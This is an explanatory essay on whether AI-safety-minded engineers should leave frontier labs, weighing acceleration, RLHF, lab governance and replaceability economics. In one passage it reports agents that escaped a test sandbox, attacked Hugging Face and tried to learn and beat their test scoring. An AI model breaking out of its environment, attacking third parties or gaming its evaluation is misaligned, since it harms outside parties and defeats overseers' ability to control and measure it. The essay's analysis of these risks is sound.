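# Should safety-minded engineers leave frontier AI labs? How to weigh the choice

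## The choice and the people who face it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Some engineers and researchers at these companies believe the technology they help build could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. A few have resigned over this risk, while others joined a lab because of it, reasoning that someone careful should be involved in the work. Whether a person with this belief should leave depends on how their job affects the risk, what would happen to the job after they left, and what they would do instead.

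*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how one engineer decided to leave. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked first on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts) for models that operate a computer, and later led a team responsible for internal research infrastructure. Zarkesh was drawn partly by the company's founding premise that the world would be better off if the people developing very powerful AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. By the late summer of 2026, Zarkesh was no longer confident that Anthropic made the world better off, and quit.

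The letter has good arguments for both sides. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with publishing safety research, bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. But Zarkesh also thinks the company sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, and that its distrust of rivals and of China hindered cooperation. Zarkesh admits to not seeing, until after leaving, how much of the reasoning for staying was motivated. People inside a lab should take that admission seriously, but someone who has just left a job also has a strong reason to conclude that the job was harmful.

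### The options

An engineer in this position can do roughly six things:

- Stay in capabilities work, which means work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful or the company more successful.
- Move to safety work in the same lab. Here the main aim is to reduce the chance that AI causes severe harm, and the job may be in technical research, security or policy.
- Move to a lab that seems more careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who later resigned in public, went from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, according to 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left the labs.
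- Leave for research or government. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice non-profit, suggests research groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.
- Leave for advocacy, such as campaigning for laws, organising protests or explaining in public what the companies are doing.
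- Stay and donate much of the pay, which people in the field call earning to give.

Some of these options can be combined. A person can save money for a year and then leave, or stay and protest. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants more staff to object loudly from inside, and some to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their own employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need.

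### What the labs do, and which work counts as safety

Labs build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pretraining, engineers use many thousands of chips to train a very large neural network to predict text and other data. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. The lab then tests the model, sells access to it, and spends the revenue, along with a great deal of investors' money, on the next one.

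Because of that loop, people who never work on a training run still contribute to it. 80,000 Hours believes that the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, communications and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so cause acceleration, meaning that very powerful AI arrives sooner and leaves less time to prepare. The exceptions are jobs that target the risk directly. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what people intend, security staff try to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and others write the company's rules for testing and releasing dangerous models.

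The two kinds of work overlap in practice. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also made them far better products and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people in the field disagree sharply about which research does.

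Organisation charts don't settle who works on safety either. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. An infrastructure engineer whose cluster runs alignment experiments in the morning and capabilities training in the afternoon does both kinds of work, and the job title doesn't show the proportion.

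### Why some staff fear their own product

The labs are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, says researchers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both men posted these views in September 2026 while still working at Anthropic.

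An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped their isolated environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) summarises the outside investigation, which found that some 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to beat it.

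It is hard to say how many people in the field share the fear. The same article covers video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, conducted with twelve current and former lab employees. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. A broader survey by AI Impacts, from December 2024, had 1,489 respondents, who put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and those who worry may well have been more likely to do so. All of these figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so they are more evidence of sincere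 concern than measurements of the risk.

Many lab employees disagree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays Axios reporting that some researchers think humans will always be able to outsmart and control their models, while others want all new training to stop. Not everyone who is worried fears extinction. Vie McCoy, who resigned from OpenAI in December 2026, expects people to survive and perhaps prosper, but under the permanent rule of machines.

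According to Marks, companies whose own staff say such things keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear a less responsible competitor would get there first. The second reason is a serious argument, and it brought many safety-minded people into the labs. Zarkesh objects that it also gives a lab a constant motive to think badly of its competitors, since the case for racing them weakens if they look trustworthy.

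### Moves in both directions, 2021 to 2026

The best-known moves, in order:

- 2021: Seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic. 80,000 Hours connects their departure to differences over safety.
- Spring 2024: Several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. The company then dissolved the team. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the safety researchers who left that year.
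- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a warning that "the world is in peril", though he did not say exactly why he was going. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising strategy. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit within 24 hours of each other for reasons that CNN could not establish.
- July 2026: Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, announced his resignation from Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* gives his reason, which was that the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
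- September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, went the other way and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee. He said on his appointment that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on course to protect the world adequately against losing control of AI, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*.
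- October 2026: David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for nuclear-style safeguards, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported.
- December 2026: McCoy left OpenAI for Coevolution, a new movement that wants humans and AI to develop side by side. The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, dates the first report of it to 4 December.

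Such a list overstates the outflow, because resignations get more news coverage than ordinary hiring. Zarkesh confirms that few people leave. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* repeats press reports that Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 by the time it filed to go public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says that many of his recruits came because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there are independent cases, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for Anthropic and published his reasons.

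The reasons on the list also vary a good deal. Hitzig's complaint about advertising and Turner's about weapons would stand even if there were no risk of extinction. So only some of the departures bear on whether a person who fears a catastrophe should leave.

### Expected value, counterfactual effect and replaceability

To compare the options, a person has to do rough arithmetic under a lot of uncertainty. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a shop offers a $60 warranty on a washing machine that has a one-in-ten chance of needing a $300 repair. Going without the warranty costs $30 in expectation, so the warranty is a bad buy for anyone who could pay for the repair.

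A catastrophe could be so bad that even tiny changes in its probability matter. If an engineer's work changed the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected effect would be 8,000 of the eight billion people alive saved or lost. The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real number for any job. But an effect of that size would outweigh almost everything else about the job. Since the work could either raise or lower the risk, the worst mistake is to be wrong about which one it does.

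The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If a driver phones for an ambulance after a crash on a busy street, and three other people have already called, the driver's call has almost no counterfactual effect, but the same call on an empty road at night might save a life.

Replaceability is the share of a person's work that would get done without them. Suppose a baker who makes 100 loaves every Saturday falls ill, and her colleagues manage to bake 80 of them. Her replaceability is 80 percent and her counterfactual effect is 20 loaves. If an engineer is highly replaceable, quitting prevents less harm when the job is harmful and loses less safety work when the job is valuable. The overall effect of leaving also depends on the counterfactual effect of whatever the engineer does next.

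### What would change the answer

Two people can share a fear, apply nearly the same test and reach different decisions about whether to stay. Nanda has said that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that McCoy left OpenAI after coming to feel that the work there was not helping to prevent the feared outcome. The answer a person reaches depends mostly on their role, company, skills and savings.

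Role matters most, because it largely determines whether the work helps or harms. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems against theft is good no matter how irresponsible the company is, but that working in an irresponsible company's communications department is definitely not good.

The further a job is from safety work, the more the choice depends on the company. Someone who builds larger models for a lab can defend the work only if they believe the lab's success makes the world safer. Outside rankings give limited help. The 80,000 Hours guide cites a scorecard that placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on avoiding extreme risks, but the guide last had a substantial update in August 2024, and it discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Companies also change, so an engineer may have to reassess an employer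 more than once. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

An engineer's skills determine how hard they are to replace at a lab and how useful they would be elsewhere. Some safety research goes much better with the strongest models and the large amounts of computing power that the labs control, so a specialist in that work may lose a lot by leaving. Someone who writes clearly about policy or can build tests for dangerous capabilities may lose much less. Temperament matters too, and 80,000 Hours thinks the labs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure and who are prepared to leave.

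The choice also depends on runway, the time a person can live on their savings at their present spending. The drop in pay can be steep even for people who never worked at a frontier lab. Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon at nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay, as Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported. Lab employees often have shares at stake too, and Anthropic's got a public market price when the company listed on 19 November 2026, as Zvi's *AI #195* noted that day. An engineer with two years of runway can take the fellowship, but one with a mortgage and most of their wealth in shares that the employer has promised but not yet handed over may be stuck for a while even after deciding to go.

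## Judging whether the present job raises or lowers the risk

An engineer judging whether a job raises or lowers the risk has to ask what the role does, what the company does, and whether a useful role in a harmful company is acceptable. Every answer depends partly on an estimate that nobody can check, and people who have thought about this for years still disagree.

### The acceleration argument

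The main case against working at a frontier lab goes like this:

1. Nobody knows yet how to make AI that is far more capable than people do what people intend.
2. Researchers and governments need time to work that out, or to agree not to build such AI.
3. The labs are trying to build it, and because they compete with each other they hurry.
4. Most jobs at a lab help it go faster, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly by bringing in customers and investors.
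5. So a person in one of these jobs leaves everyone with less time, which raises the risk.

80,000 Hours finds this simple argument very powerful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) while nobody knows how to build it safely. It makes exceptions for work that probably reduces the risk more than it adds to it, which it thinks is often true of jobs aimed directly at reducing the danger. It recommends avoiding other jobs unless a person trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to feel really good about helping it succeed.

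80,000 Hours' advice has become more cautious. It revised its 2023 review because events over the following year had made it more concerned about these companies. *What should you do next?*, a newer but undated 80,000 Hours page that cites sources from 2026, encourages lab employees to use their "rare expertise and influence" while they still have it. The page doesn't replace the rule of thumb, so the 2024 version still applies, including its outdated parts.

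Suppose a job brings very powerful AI forward by *d* days, each lost day adds *r* to the probability of a catastrophe, and the job's safety benefits reduce that probability by *s*. The job raises the risk if *d* × *r* is larger than *s*. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and *r* is especially hard to guess because it depends on what researchers and governments would do with an extra day.

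### When speed may matter less

One reply is that some technical work hardly affects *d*. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications on it, accelerated AI less than training larger models did. But it added that better products attract investment, which pays for faster progress later.

This was reasonable at the time, but it's much weaker now. Until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Researchers then developed new techniques for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. From then on, tripling the computing power for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for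 pretraining. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with the same $2 million of post-training can perform equally well with only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

AI progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of model ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' turn to reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove a causal link.

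The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives surprisingly poor returns as labs spend more on it, and that most of its gains come from letting a model think for longer. If he is right, progress will be slower than many people expect. But even on his account, models need the training to make good use of the extra thinking, so an engineer who does reinforcement learning at a lab today shouldn't rely on the 2024 exception.

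Another reply concerns *r*. If AI research stopped for five years while chips kept improving, labs could train models with much more computing power than before once it restarted, and AI might leap ahead instead of improving gradually. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. It could be dangerous because safety researchers would have less time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

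Nobody knows whether AI progress would catch up quickly after a pause. AI Impacts looked for similar cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and its short answer was that there aren't any. The closest match in the discussion of that post is land speed records, where some catching up happened but didn't last. One reader objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This seems like a good objection to such comparisons, and it leaves the question open.

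But the overhang has to be very large to make acceleration good. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano believes that effects of this sort cancel most of the benefit of the particular slowdown he discusses. If they don't cancel all of it, going faster still does harm, though less. OpenAI has also argued that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has undermined this argument by pursuing huge computing projects, since more chips would make a later jump bigger.

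### What each job does

Pretraining is the clearest case of work that speeds up AI development. 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up models probably contributes most to this acceleration, though better designs, algorithms and data also contribute substantially. Pretraining has little direct safety benefit, so an engineer's justification for doing it depends almost entirely on the company being good for the world.

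Some people take such a job for a few years to learn skills that they can later use for safety. One anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours defended this by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher therefore adds only a six-thousandth to the field, and the adviser expected the later benefit to safety to be much bigger. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify almost anything. The fraction also understates the effect of someone at a frontier lab, whose team is far smaller than 6,000 people and much closer to the work that affects the risk.

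Product engineers affect the date less directly, by bringing in money for the next training run, as do sales, fundraising and communications staff. It's hard to say how much any one of them contributes, but almost all of this work raises the risk unless the company itself reduces it. But an operations manager who helps the safety team work with the rest of the company may do a lot of good, and 80,000 Hours guesses that such roles are often helpful.

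Security is the job most likely to be useful at every lab. Thieves who copy a model's weights get the finished system without any of the lab's restrictions on its use, and a careless company or government may end up with a model it couldn't have built for years. But security staff also protect the lab's commercial lead, and they can't prevent harm from what the lab itself chooses to do with the model.

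Alignment research varies much more. It can reduce the chance that a powerful model does something disastrous, and it can also remove a fault that was keeping a product off the market. Joe Rogero, who argues against taking any job at a frontier lab, gives several examples of how the labs can turn safety research into progress:

- Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise other AI, depends on building systems that match or surpass human researchers before anyone has solved alignment.
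- Developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for making a model more capable.
- Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, may show engineers how to make models more efficient.

All three are real possibilities, but it is much harder to establish from outside a lab how often they happen and whether they outweigh the safety gained. People inside have reasons to take a generous view.

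Policy staff who write the company's own safety rules can reduce the risk if the company still follows them when that becomes expensive. Other policy staff try to influence governments. 80,000 Hours credits lab governance staff with contributing to the American executive order on safe AI, but worries about the conflict of interest when companies help write rules for themselves and their competitors. A policy employee can look at what the company lobbies for, especially whether it supports any rule that goes against its own interests.

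Jobs also change after people accept them. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other positions, and it advises employees to watch for the same drift after they join. An engineer can check for this by listing their projects from the past six months and asking which teams used the results. If the team preparing the next release used most of them, the job is mostly capabilities work.

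### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of safety research speeding up the field. OpenAI's 2022 version had three steps. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked different answers from the model, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used the second model's scores as the reward for training the first.

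*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback that had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The paper concludes that, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was better value than training larger models. It also describes a way to avoid most of the loss of ability that the training caused on other tasks. Safety researchers want this because companies tend not to adopt a technique that makes their models worse. But a safety technique that improves the product at little expense is also very useful commercially.

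ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In January 2023, Christiano defended the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In the comments on his post, Oliver Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought the easy chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF did.

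Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, so his extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra money did perhaps three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went towards building general intelligence. Neither could point to a measurement that would settle this.

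Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

For the sum above, suppose that a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point (an invented number). Losing four days would then raise that chance by about 1 in 9,000, and Christiano's work would have made the world safer only if its safety benefits were larger than that. He thinks they were. RLHF gave researchers a basic method that worked, let them study its failures in real systems, and provided components for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other while a person judges. But an engineer who chose a different value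 for a year's delay could easily get a different answer.

Christiano also believes somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later, so the work changed the date by less than its commercial success suggests. A commenter replied that the safety benefits would then have come anyway too. That's a fair point, although doing something earlier, or with more attention to safety, can still matter. Finally, Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable language models already were, making a later change more abrupt.

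He and his critics disagree mostly about whether methods based on human judgement can keep working as AI becomes more capable than the people judging it. He concedes that most of the benefits aren't real if the approach is impractical. He also doesn't think RLHF research is automatically good. A researcher should be able to name an important failure the work addresses, such as models giving wrong answers in areas where human supervisors can't easily tell. Making the model more helpful doesn't meet that standard, because the company would pay for that work anyway.

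### Whether a careful lab does net good

For anyone in pretraining, product or sales, the decision depends mainly on the company. The usual defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it's better for a careful company to be in front than a careless one. 80,000 Hours says such a company could, among other things, test its models for danger and warn others, share safety research on the most advanced systems, and lobby for useful laws. Most of these require the company to stay near the front, or at least work better if it does. There is some evidence that a careful company can influence the others. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks within about a year, apparently influenced by it.

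Carlsmith accepted a version of this defence when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or any of its competitors to try. But he also thinks that Anthropic is unusually likely to do the useful things that only a leading company can do, that these outweigh its contribution to the race, and that the current situation would be worse without Anthropic.

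That comparison is very hard to make. Carlsmith acknowledges that the answer could depend on what Anthropic's employees would have done if the company didn't exist. Some might have worked for governments or independent research groups, while others might have stayed at OpenAI and made it either more careful or more capable. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* believes career advice has already drawn ethically motivated people into the companies and so weakened the role academics could have played as independent critics and government advisers. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he agrees that the concentration of safety talent there is a real concern.

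The defence also depends on trusting the company to stay careful when this becomes expensive. 80,000 Hours thinks that commercial pressure makes all these companies behave more alike, and recommends looking for costly actions rather than believing statements. OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal structures. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in late 2023 over alleged dishonesty, but he returned after employees threatened to leave, and replaced the board. Habryka has said he can judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he could judge the character of those at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Carlsmith himself is wary of any argument that needs Anthropic to make a crippling commercial sacrifice.

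Rogero rejects the comparison between careful and careless labs. He thinks every existing plan for avoiding extinction is terrible, so he judges a company by whether it would notice that its efforts were failing and stop. In his view, every major lab fails this test. Anthropic's delay of its next large training run, which Zarkesh acknowledges, is some evidence that a lab can slow down, but a delay is much less than stopping. Rogero is also forecasting what companies will do under pressure, and he can't verify his forecast any more than Carlsmith can verify his own.

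Michael Dickens goes further and argues that a frontier company should shut down and announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that the company doesn't know how to make it safe, and that it refuses to be responsible for building it. He thinks governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that gave up its business for this reason, and rivals would find it harder to claim that nobody else is willing to slow down. Dickens thinks this would work better than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side, though he doesn't expect it to solve the whole problem.

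One objection is that the world would lose the company's safety research. Dickens replies that this research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that much of it could continue on existing models. Alternatively, the company could stop building stronger models and spend its remaining money on safety and international coordination. Others doubt the announcement would have the effect he hopes for. One reader thought most of the public would see the closure of any lab except OpenAI or Anthropic as an ordinary business failure. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that in an unclear case his decision to pause would depend on whether it would lead to regulation and similar action by other companies, or whether those companies would laugh and carry on.

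Although engineers can't in practice close their employer, Dickens's proposal is a useful test for staff who say their company needs to win. If they would be relieved to see it close tomorrow, they don't really believe its success makes the world safer, and they need some other reason to help it grow.

### A useful role in a harmful company

Some people have another reason, because their own work reduces the risk. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world, but he says this isn't decisive for him. He reasons that an employee by default adds a little strength to whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But a particular employee's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people at companies he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there. 80,000 Hours agrees that a person can reduce the risk from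 inside a company that is increasing it overall.

Rogero thinks this underestimates what a company gets from its safety staff. His concern is their own research, rather than managers forcing them to build more powerful models. He expects most of that research to leave the hard problems unsolved while making the company's work easier to continue or to excuse. A safety team can reassure regulators and attract idealistic recruits even if its research achieves very little. Carlsmith takes part of this seriously. He published his disagreements with the company partly because he worried that people would read his move as an endorsement.

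Some people believe it's wrong to contribute to a project that might kill everyone, even if their own part in it is beneficial. Carlsmith considers this objection separately from the expected results. His intuition, which he doesn't claim to have proved, is that at least some safety researchers at the labs are acting rightly. Someone who holds the stricter view can reasonably leave a useful job on principle, while recognising that the risk may go up slightly as a result.

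Rogero always answers no when engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier lab. This rule usefully protects people from talking themselves into a well-paid job with an argument that nobody can check. That concern applies to Carlsmith too, who accepted Anthropic shares despite the conflict of interest. But the rule treats a security engineer who stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model the same as an engineer who makes the next model larger, and the evidence for the two is very different. The rule is more convincing as a strong default, with the burden of proof on the person who wants to be an exception.

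Carlsmith's argument can justify staying at a harmful company only for someone who can explain how their own work makes a catastrophe less likely. It doesn't justify staying for a pretraining engineer who has concluded that the company is harmful, because that engineer's work consists mostly of helping the company.

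## Estimating what changes inside the lab if one person leaves

If an engineer quits, the lab will probably hire someone else. An engineer who concludes that their job raises the risk therefore still has to estimate how much of the harm would stop if they left. A safety researcher who worries about leaving useful work undone has to estimate how much of that work would stop. Economists' simple model of what happens to employment when one worker withdraws is a reasonable starting point for both estimates.

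### The labour-market model

Suppose 3,000 engineers do a certain kind of work at the frontier labs, and one of them leaves the field. At current pay the labs still want 3,000 people, but only 2,999 want the jobs, so the labs have to offer slightly more. Higher pay attracts some people from other work, but it also leads the labs to employ slightly fewer engineers than before. Pay stops rising when the number of people who want the jobs matches the number of jobs again.

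How much of the gap newcomers fill depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly a quantity responds to a price. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut the number of jobs for the same rise. (Neither letter has the meaning it had in the earlier sum about lost days.)

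If *N* is the number of workers and *x* is the proportional rise in pay, newcomers take *s* × *x* × *N* jobs and the labs cut *d* × *x* × *N* jobs. Together these have to account for the one person who left:

*s* × *x* × *N* + *d* × *x* × *N* = 1

So *x* × *N* equals 1 / (*d* + *s*), and it follows that:

- employment falls by *d* / (*d* + *s*)
- newcomers replace *s* / (*d* + *s*)

If *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, employment falls by one third of a job when one engineer leaves, and newcomers do the other two thirds of that engineer's work. With 3,000 engineers, pay would rise by one part in 9,000, or $50 a year on a salary of $450,000.

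The two-thirds figure is an average over many departures, so if three engineers quit, the labs would replace about two of them. A lab either replaces a particular engineer or doesn't, and it wouldn't respond to one resignation by giving everyone a $50 raise. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* defends using the model for one person on the grounds that its predictions hold on average. If a thousand extra workers change a market, each has a thousandth of the effect in expectation, because any one of them might be the one who makes an employer adjust.

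The article estimates how many jobs are added when someone joins a field, and the same reasoning works in reverse when someone leaves. If the two elasticities are equal, one more person adds half a job. The figure is close to zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. The article estimates less than half a job in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to and from other industries, and more than half in charities, whose workers often specifically want charity work. In very specialised jobs, employers may have vacancies they can't fill, so one more person adds close to one job.

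Lab employees probably fall at different points in this range. Thousands of people at other technology companies could learn to maintain a lab's billing system fairly quickly, so if an engineer doing that job left, newcomers would do most of the work. One of the few engineers who have kept a very large training run going is much harder to replace. Brookings, a Washington research institute, attributes AI researchers' unusual power over their employers to supply and demand, and describes the risk of losing staff as potentially fatal for the labs.

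Nobody has good estimates of either elasticity for this market, and they are hard to get even for ordinary jobs. One study that 80,000 Hours cites put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If *d* were 1, employment would fall by about 21 percent of a job with a supply elasticity of 3.8 and by about 91 percent with one of 0.1. An engineer who wants a number for their own job should therefore use a wide range. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has suggested 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

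### Firms that hire everyone good enough

Some firms don't seem to fit the model. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires as many qualified people as it can find, a practice he calls threshold hiring. A new hire at such a firm doesn't take anyone else's place. When someone leaves, the firm is one person smaller, because it was already hiring everyone who met its standard. In the formula, *d* is infinite and employment falls by a whole job.

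This would be an important result for AI, because a lab that is growing as fast as it can find good researchers looks a lot like Jane Street. But Christiano replied to Kuhn that a firm's hiring standard depends on how crowded the whole industry is, because that affects how much money the firm expects to make from each hire. Firms become choosier as more people enter the industry, and as people leave, they take candidates they would once have rejected. Christiano concluded that one person's effect, even on a firm that hires this way, is much closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand answer than to one whole job.

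I find Christiano's reply convincing for the long run, though relaxing a standard takes time.

A lab that loses a leading researcher this spring may not find an equally good replacement until next year. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years should give that delay a lot of weight.

### The person who takes the job

The formula counts people and assumes that they are all equally good. Let *q* be the replacement's output compared with the leaver's, so that 0.8 means a fifth less. The work lost when one person leaves is then:

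1 − *q* × *s* / (*d* + *s*)

With *d* = 1, *s* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, the lab loses about 47 percent of the leaver's work instead of 33 percent. If the replacement is one and a half times as productive as the leaver, the lab loses nothing, and if the replacement is even more productive, the resignation speeds the lab up.

80,000 Hours thinks the lower values of *q* are more likely. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but a person who got the offer probably does the work better than the next candidate would have. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. Both points count against the common excuse that one more person makes no difference because so many apply to AI companies.

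80,000 Hours helped popularise the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. In its early days it sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly because the idea may have discouraged people from joining useful organisations. The article's main objection is that replaceability shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, so someone who takes a harmful job could still do a lot of harm.

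It also points out that the replacement would otherwise have been doing something else. If a lab fills a vacancy with an engineer from a rival, the rival loses that engineer's work, so the industry as a whole may still slow down. If it hires someone from an independent safety group, safety research loses that person's work. If an engineer leaves one frontier lab for another, the industry hasn't lost anybody.

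These chains quickly become impossible to follow, so 80,000 Hours recommends either researching the particular job or relying on more robust considerations, such as whether the organisation does valuable work and whether the person is good at it. Someone already inside a lab can easily do some of this research by looking at the last few people who left their team: how long each post stayed empty, which projects stopped, and which ones colleagues absorbed by working longer hours or handing tasks to AI. If a project carried on without much delay, its former owner was more replaceable than you would guess from their job title.

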